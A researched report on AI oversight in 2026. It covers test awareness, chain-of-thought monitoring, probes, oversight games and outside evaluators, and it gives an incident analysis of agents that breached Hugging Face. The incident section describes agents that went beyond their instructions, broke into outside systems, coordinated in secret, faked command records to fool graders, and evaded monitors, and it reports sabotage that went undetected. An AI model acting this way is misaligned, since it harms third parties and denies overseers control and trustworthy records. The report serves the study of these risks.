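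How much a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a safety result depends on how often the suspicion arises and how much it changes the model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. Across all the models with readable reasoning, such suspicion appeared in only 6% of the runs in which the model steered a robot step by step. At that frequency, a gap of 15 percentage points lowers the overall rate of unsafe behaviour by about one point. If a model suspected a test 80% of the time, the same gap would lower the rate by 12 points, and the test would seriously understate the danger.

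Suspecting a test may not be what causes the gap, however, since tasks that look like tests may differ in other ways. In one run, the model suspected a test, guessed that the tester wanted the job done, and went ahead with a hazardous pour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that claims based on safety tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

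Testers have responded by making tests more like real use and starting them earlier. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that testing only the finished model could not have prevented the July breach at Hugging Face, which happened during development. OpenAI now requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before its own staff may use them. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also called for tests that follow a whole conversation, because a model may refuse a harmful request at first and give in later.

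### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working on a problem. People, or more often other models, can check it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to use a forbidden file, and sometimes catch them early enough to stop the action. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI credits this monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. In 2025, several of the company's researchers co-wrote a paper calling the method valuable but "fragile". It is fragile because a model can reach a decision without writing down everything that led to it.

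In September, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

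*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from Astra's system card saying that the decline also appeared in the company's standard tests. The Stack quotes another passage, which says that monitorability was "significantly lower" than Sol's at most output lengths. The tests measure how much a model's reasoning reveals when it misbehaves, so better behaviour cannot explain the decline. Lower monitorability could even make a model look better behaved than it is. Monitors flagged Astra half as often as Sol in simulated coding work, but if they relied on the chain of thought, they may have missed some of what Astra did.

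OpenAI responded by monitoring more widely, and now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer's copy of Astra uses tools, which takes considerable computing power. It also says the results show a need for methods that do not depend on the chain of thought. Kumari reports that in October the company described testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts to disable the monitors. Wider monitoring helps with ordinary lapses that a model makes no effort to conceal, but much less with deliberate concealment, which the evasion tests measured.

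Companies could also lose this method through their own design choices. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers". In an ordinary language model, each piece of text passes once through a stack of processing layers. A looped model can use the same layers several times, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might go further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to accept slower or more expensive models than its rivals.

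### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also record the numbers a model computes during known tests and known real tasks, then fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to tell the two apart. When they apply the probe to a new case, it may show that the model has registered a test even if the model has written nothing about it.

Researchers can also change the numbers and see what the model does, which they call steering. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal signs of test recognition changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. A tester could use steering to weaken that recognition and get a better idea of how the model would behave if it took the situation to be real, which is an advance on a problem that seemed to undermine every test. Anthropic has done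 experiments of this kind on its own models.

Probes also have limits. Researchers have to know what they are looking for and need many clear examples of it. Examples of tests are easy to find, but nobody has a collection of confirmed cases in which frontier models secretly planned against their developers. A probe trained mostly on tests that were multiple-choice quizzes may also end up detecting quizzes instead of tests. Outsiders usually cannot use these methods on the most capable models, because the companies keep the models' internal numbers private.

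### AI systems that check other AI systems

AI can check work faster and at a larger scale than people can, and it may get better at checking as its other abilities improve. It can also help make models safer, which leaves less for oversight to catch. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, seeking power and giving away private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

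The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because each person had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, so a company could afford far more attempts with agents.

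Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model improve a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 and, in about 60 hours, raised its alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The two models were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace, so the result is little evidence about overseeing a much more capable model.

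Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied larger gaps. They borrowed the Elo system that rates chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11. The researchers had models play four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to catch it. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points weaker in general ability. General ability counts for more in some games than in others, so the results differ.

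| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, the estimated success rate falls further as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent widens. In every game but Backdoor Code, however, extra ability helped the overseer more than the opponent, so oversight in those games could get easier if both sides improved together. The games are crude, so the general pattern is more believable than the exact percentages. The models were playing villains on instruction, and a third model decided whether the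 fictional AI had escaped.

A possible way round the problem is a chain, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. This helps only if catching misbehaviour is easier than getting away with it. Suppose oversight is a game in which overseer and opponent are evenly matched at equal ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. An overseer that is 400 points weaker than its opponent succeeds 9% of the time, while a chain of four 100-point steps succeeds less than 2% of the time, because every step has to work. But if the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two equal steps succeeds 58% of the time.

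Above all, people must be able to trust the system that does the checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that the system's honesty is not enough. The paper describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps judge whether the next is safe. Many of these judgements have no clear right answer, such as whether a model that behaves well on a set of tests will also behave well in a situation nobody has tried. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting. The AI could therefore produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone.

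Checkers can also share blind spots. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second checker adds nothing, and neither would more checkers like them. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, are likely to miss the same faults. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the monitor was the same model as the agents it watched. It caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. The researchers say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so this rate does not show how the monitor would cope with agents that were.

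In other sciences, many errors are corrected because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues note that this safeguard is missing if the way to discover an error is to release a dangerous system. A developer can reduce the problem by using different kinds of checkers, planting known faults to see which ones the checkers catch, and having people examine a random sample of what the checkers approve. But planted faults reveal only the blind spots that somebody thought to test for.

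People already have to rely on checkers they do not fully trust. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

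A reliable monitor can still leave people with too much to read. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then have to find 95 real problems among about 10,000 false alarms. For about half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless action in 10,000.

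### How late methods fall behind

New ways of checking AI systems take time to develop, and the systems change in the meantime. Suppose researchers need 12 months to build a method for supervising tasks of the length that agents can do today. If that length doubles every four months, it will double three times before the method is ready, and agents will be doing tasks eight times as long. In general, if a method takes T months to build and task length doubles every d months, tasks will be 2^(T/d) times as long by the time the method is ready.

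| Time to build the method | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

AI can shorten the delay. If it helps researchers finish in six months, tasks will have become only 2.8 times as long. But if it also speeds up progress so that task length doubles every two months, tasks will again be eight times as long, because the increase depends only on the ratio of research time to doubling time. Better AI therefore closes the gap only if it speeds up work on oversight more than work on capabilities.

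There is reason to doubt that human oversight is improving as fast as the systems. Researchers can usually tell quickly whether a model has become better at coding, but it is much harder to tell whether it has become more trustworthy. Chen and colleagues succeeded partly because they could measure each fault after half an hour of training. They expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

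The calculation is misleading for methods that do not depend on the length of the task. Disconnecting a computer from the internet works as well against an agent that has been running for a month as against one that started a minute ago. Some long tasks are also easy to check. A mathematical proof may take weeks to find, but if the agent writes it in a suitable formal language, a simple program can verify it in minutes. A method that arrives late is still useful, because agents will still do plenty of short tasks. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the growing number of agents. The reviewers at the software company fell behind mainly because there were many more changes to read.

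### Rules and outside inspection

These methods are of limited use to the public if only the developer sees the results. In autumn 2026, companies began to let independent evaluators work on the inside, with access to unreleased models and internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

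OpenAI followed in November by signing agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the insides of models during training.

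OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the agreements fall short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security and choose which staff Apollo's assessors speak to. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

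Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. It is still an improvement on the summer. Apollo will have four months on site, while the investigators of the July breach had six days. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

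Few rules oblige developers to accept outside scrutiny. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary. In the European Union, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Such legal powers will remain useful as AI agents take on longer tasks, but auditors will depend on the same tests, monitors and probes as everyone else. At the faster pace, agents in January 2028 would be doing tasks about nine times as long as those of December 2026.

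## What do the incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to access. In the most serious case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The incidents show that a company can lose control of its agents for days without knowing it. They provide much less evidence about whether people could lose control permanently.

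### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. Each agent was told to use only that weakness and that it would fail if it used another. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in the versions it gives customers. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

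Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the hidden string. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, one of them discovered that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and left one asking for help. Others found it and answered.

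Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that the agents needed only a few hours to work out the hidden string for any task, which an agent could have submitted to pass. But the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI had set up a grader to review the record of their work and disqualify them, so they spent the next days trying to fool it.

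Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records showing how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. They copied private data, including four private collections of code, and gained administrator access to some of the company's systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

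The attack was mostly over before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

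On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems, where agents had gained administrator control of a group of computers. On 20 July OpenAI connected this activity to its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier, and stopped the test. It told the public the next day.

OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

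| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The behaviour continued |
| 27 June | An alarm about activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym test | Staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken over the software store, after it crashed | OpenAI replaced the store, fixed the known weakness and resumed testing on 7 July |
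| 19 July | An alarm about its own research systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

The staff who traced the June alarm knew that agents were using the store as a message board, but the managers responsible for handling incidents did not understand what that meant. The company had this information for weeks, so better monitoring would have helped only if someone had understood the alarms and had the authority to stop the work.

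### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were more interested in learning how the grader worked than in stealing answers. They had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the grader and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, and found the two motives hard to tell apart. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The investigators' explanation seems more likely, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution.

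On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, not out of hostility. Fortune (2026) went further in July and suggested that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Investigators later read the agents' chains of thought, which contradict this. One agent noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

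A few agents held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

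Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. An agent could learn how the grader worked only by submitting its work, which ended its run, so other agents recruited volunteers to submit theirs and send back what they found. One agent hesitated because it had a lot of working time left. The others urged it on, and it agreed after reasoning that its chances of passing were probably close to zero.

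OpenAI traced much of this behaviour to training. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model, not meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that cheating and attempts to get into off-limits parts of the system had both become more common as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Training then strengthened that habit, just as it strengthened hidden rule-breaking by the agent with the payroll files.

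The evidence has gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only a short period, which excluded the earlier training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The account of how the agents' habits arose is therefore OpenAI's own. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although it had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their findings about what the agents did are more reliable, because they had just over 90% of the agents' message board activity from the days they studied.

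### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each, the company was testing a model's hacking skills and had connected it to the internet by mistake. The Hindustan Times describes what followed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to target a fictional company, but it reached a real one with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its task before stopping. Mythos 5 published harmful software that real computers then installed.

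The case of Opus 4.7 looks the most like an ordinary accident, as when a demolition crew does its job but knocks down the wrong house because the work order has the wrong address. The research model, by contrast, broke into accounts that were unrelated to its task. But it stopped, unlike nearly all of the agents at Hugging Face.

In August AISI reported that models had taken 19 actions it had not authorized, across 10 of 122 test runs. The Hindustan Times reports that the models were prone to social engineering, and that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. One run in 12 is a high rate for conduct that testers had not allowed, but it comes from hacking tests and is weak evidence of how often models would do such things in ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight. In a later AISI experiment, Mythos 5 kept attacking after learning that its target was a real person,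 which makes confusion a less convincing explanation.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after losing its working memory in a reset, had written programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and no email went out. OpenAI thinks the cause may be training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden by an attacker in text that an AI system reads. This was the least harmful of the incidents, but it is in one way the hardest to explain, because copying the email would not obviously have helped with any task, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

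The behaviour has also appeared outside American companies and hacking tests. In December 2025 researchers working with ROME, an agent built on models from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed that it was trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Mining uses computing power to earn money, so this is an example of the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted in 2008. A single case is not enough to establish whether the agent was trying to earn money for some further purpose or had learned the behaviour by accident.

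### Are incidents becoming more common?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, tracks reports of AI systems slipping out of control. It counted about 340 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, the highest rate it had recorded.

The centre counts a wide range of incidents. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists systems that escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. On that description, a coding assistant's false claim to have run a test and the whole attack on Hugging Face could each count as one incident. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much harm AI is doing.

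According to the same summary, July's figure was nearly double June's, but the August peak was only 8% above the 10.5 a day reached in March. June must have had roughly five a day, so the rate fell by about half in the spring and then recovered. AI systems did not become less capable between March and June, so something other than capability must drive much of the month-to-month change.

More use could explain part of the rise. If agents misbehave once in every million tasks and people give them twice as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles even if the agents are no worse. Telling whether agents are becoming less reliable would require dividing the number of incidents by the number of tasks, which no one outside the AI companies knows. More reporting could also explain part of the rise. The centre can count only the incidents that somebody reports, and Hugging Face's announcement on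 16 July gave people a reason to look for similar cases and talk about them. But that publicity can't explain the peak in March, which came before the announcement.

Incident counts depend heavily on the method. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May through July, or about 1.6 a day. That is a seventh of the centre's peak rate, even though the database covers many kinds of harm, not only loss of control. Neither count can show that agents are becoming more dangerous. Tests that put different models in the same situation are better evidence of whether they are, and their results are mixed.

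### Bad engineering or loss of control?

Yann LeCun, in a Fortune interview on 1 October, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed incidents like these on leaky sandboxes and poor management. On this view, the agents did what people had asked, and the companies failed to contain them.

A lot of evidence suggests that the companies were at fault. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, ignored alarms and restarted the test two days after finding that someone had taken over its software store. Anthropic mistakenly connected its models to the internet four times. OpenAI also reports that in later experiments the agents' tendency to break into off-limits systems fell more than a hundredfold when they had the same instructions and set-up as its customers' agents. Those experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Still, if the result holds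 up, the company could have prevented most of the damage with measures it already had.

The claim that the agents did what people had asked is much weaker. The instructions ruled out every method but one, and the agents wrote in their chains of thought that they were going beyond their task. The agents that sacrificed their own runs weren't even completing their own task. The claim is true only if "what people asked" means getting a passing score by any means, which nobody at OpenAI wanted.

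Stuart Russell draws the opposite conclusion. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he said in November, according to the Hindustan Times. He added that agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing, and that the same could easily happen in financial markets. OpenAI's report confirms that agents gained administrator control of some research computers, but doesn't give their share of the total. According to the report, customers' data and products were unaffected. Paul Christiano also treats the incidents as evidence that training can produce agents that undermine human control.

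LeCun and Russell disagree less than it seems. LeCun could accept Russell's explanation, which is that OpenAI asked its agents to do well in an exam and they stole information to do so. Neither man thinks the agents acted out of malice. Both can be right about the cause, because the incident had more than one. A leaky sandbox explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that they knew was off limits.

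OpenAI considers the Hugging Face breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The remedy depends on whether alignment was part of the problem. If only the sandbox had failed, a better sandbox would be enough. But if training has taught an agent to break rules when it gets stuck, it may do so wherever it has access to the internet, email or accounts. The agent that wrote the email programs, for example, did so without escaping from a sandbox.

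### Which incidents count as loss of control?

Nobody intended the actions in these incidents. Whether the incidents meet the UN panel's definition of loss of control depends on whether people could see what was happening and stop it. How permanent any loss was depends on whether they could undo the effects.

The attack on Hugging Face meets the definition, because for nine days OpenAI did not know it had a reason to switch off its agents. The records were also less trustworthy than they looked. In at least 7% of those the investigators checked, an agent had made it appear that it ran one command while it ran another. The examples they found were small, obvious trials meant to deceive the automatic grader, but people rely on the same records to see what agents have done.

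Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it regained control within days. It removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, began rebuilding the affected systems and stopped all work with the research model by 25 July. It could not make the copied data private again. A developer can therefore regain control even when some of the harm is permanent.

Anthropic's incidents also qualify, at least briefly, because the models had already affected real people's systems before anyone stopped them. The company could end each test, but the owner of the deleted records would need a backup to recover them. AISI's runs are closer to the borderline. The models did things AISI hadn't authorized, but in tests meant to observe how models behave, and there is no sign that AISI could not have stopped them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026)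 nevertheless places one of the incidents from AISI's testing at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale, along with two other incidents from the summer.

The email programs do not meet the definition, since the agent never ran them and there was nothing to stop. They are better described as a near miss. Airlines investigate near misses because the same fault may cause a crash next time, and an unexplained near miss deserves attention even if it caused no harm.

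### From a brief loss to a permanent one

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks losses of control by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The attack on Hugging Face was severe for one company but not very persistent. The agents stopped when OpenAI's computers stopped running them. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, several noticed that their logins no longer worked. One decided to wait until the service recovered, and another posted on the message board that the login was dead. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

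A permanent loss of control would require agents that keep running after people discover them, perhaps on computers that their developers don't control. They would also need to have a goal that outlasts a single test and to withstand people's efforts to stop them. The agents in July did none of this, and it is unclear whether they were not capable enough or had no reason to try, given their task. Better models may be capable enough, but if the July agents lacked a reason, the danger depends more on what sort of work people give agents and for how long.

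The incidents are strong evidence for two steps in the argument behind the fear, that capable systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions and that oversight can lag well behind those systems. They are weak evidence that a loss of control could become permanent. Someone who expects AI to escape human control for good would have predicted something like the events of July, but so would someone who expects a long series of accidents that people clean up and learn from. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says that it might be the last one people get. "A major warning shot" is a fair description of the evidence, but the claim that it might be the last is a personal forecast about how quickly later systems will become too dangerous to learn from.

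OpenAI's first repair failed, which is the most worrying detail for the longer term. On 6 July it deleted the agents' messages and closed the route they had used to take over the software store. By 8 July, a day after testing resumed, other agents had found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet. On 19 July agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The problem continued after the agents that caused it were gone because the people repairing the damage did not yet know how far it went. This did not require any agent to plan for it or resist being switched off.

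## Who is warning, and how far should a non-expert trust them?

The incidents of 2026 cannot settle whether people could permanently lose control of AI, so anyone who fears that has to rely largely on experts. Several of the best-known experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, while others put it close to zero. A non-expert is unlikely to work out who is right, but can more easily check what each expert predicts, whether they reached their views independently, and how their earlier forecasts turned out.

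### An old worry

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the possibility of losing control to machines in a 1951 lecture. He thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control". In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener described in *Science* how this might happen. A machine might do what people asked so fast that they couldn't step in before it finished, even if they had asked for the wrong thing. He warned that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want.

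In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement shows that many experts took the danger seriously, but not how seriously, because people could sign without agreeing on how extinction might happen, when, or how likely it was.

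### What the leading figures claim

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models. *Geoffrey Hinton avertizează*, a Romanian report on a BBC interview from December 2024, gives his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he expects AI systems to seek power and self-preservation, much as Omohundro argued, and thinks they may come to treat people as obstacles. His latest warning, from a Guardian interview relayed in 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), is that a smaller disaster, an AI "Chernobyl", could come this year or next. It might be a worldwide blackout or a hack that stops payments for a week. He expects humanity to recover from it and does not call himself a doomer.

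Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, fears systems that are much smarter than people and aim to preserve themselves. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. Two years later he told the Wall Street Journal that even 1% would be unacceptable, so his case does not depend on the higher figure. Russell traces the danger to objectives that people specify badly, and says more about how to design machines than about the odds.

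Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives an AI system drives that nobody chose. They expect a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, to kill everyone if it is built with methods like today's, leaving no chance to try again. But they are campaigning to prevent anyone from building it. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, host Yascha Mounk recalls that Soares seemed too pessimistic about the technology and surprisingly optimistic that public policy could stop it. Someone can be nearly certain that superintelligence would be fatal and still think humanity has a fair chance of surviving, if they think people can be stopped from building it.

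On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his post on X, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He later told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't clever enough to outsmart people on that scale. But he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

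Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Like Coxon, he thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about superintelligence. He says Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days after Coxon resigned. He described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his fear that in six to twelve months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be catastrophic but survivable. Amodei was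 describing what such a swarm might be able to do, not predicting that one will do it.

Amodei wants to use a slowdown of "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that the US government let companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law, and that democracies seek cooperation from authoritarian governments. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* stresses that he was not asking for a pause. He thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and wants democracies to keep as large a lead over China as they can. China might see little reason to slow down on those terms.

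### What Christiano said

Paul Christiano's figures need particular care because he gave several within ten weeks, for different events and under different conditions. His September figures for an irreversible loss of control, 4% over one year and 15% over three, take everything into account, including any precautions he expected people to take. They also imply that the danger grows, since the risk must average about 6% a year in the second and third years for the total to reach 15%.

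On 9 November, in the first of three lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military. According to the transcript, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he declined to put a number on that risk. Later he said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He gave no time period for that estimate and hoped that the real probability was much lower. Reporting that he sees a 50% chance of a takeover within three years would wrongly combine the two statements.

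A week later he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Constantin (2026) also reports his view that the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. The article's title, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is a fair summary, but his own words are less precise. September's 4% would also fit them if one compares ratios, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

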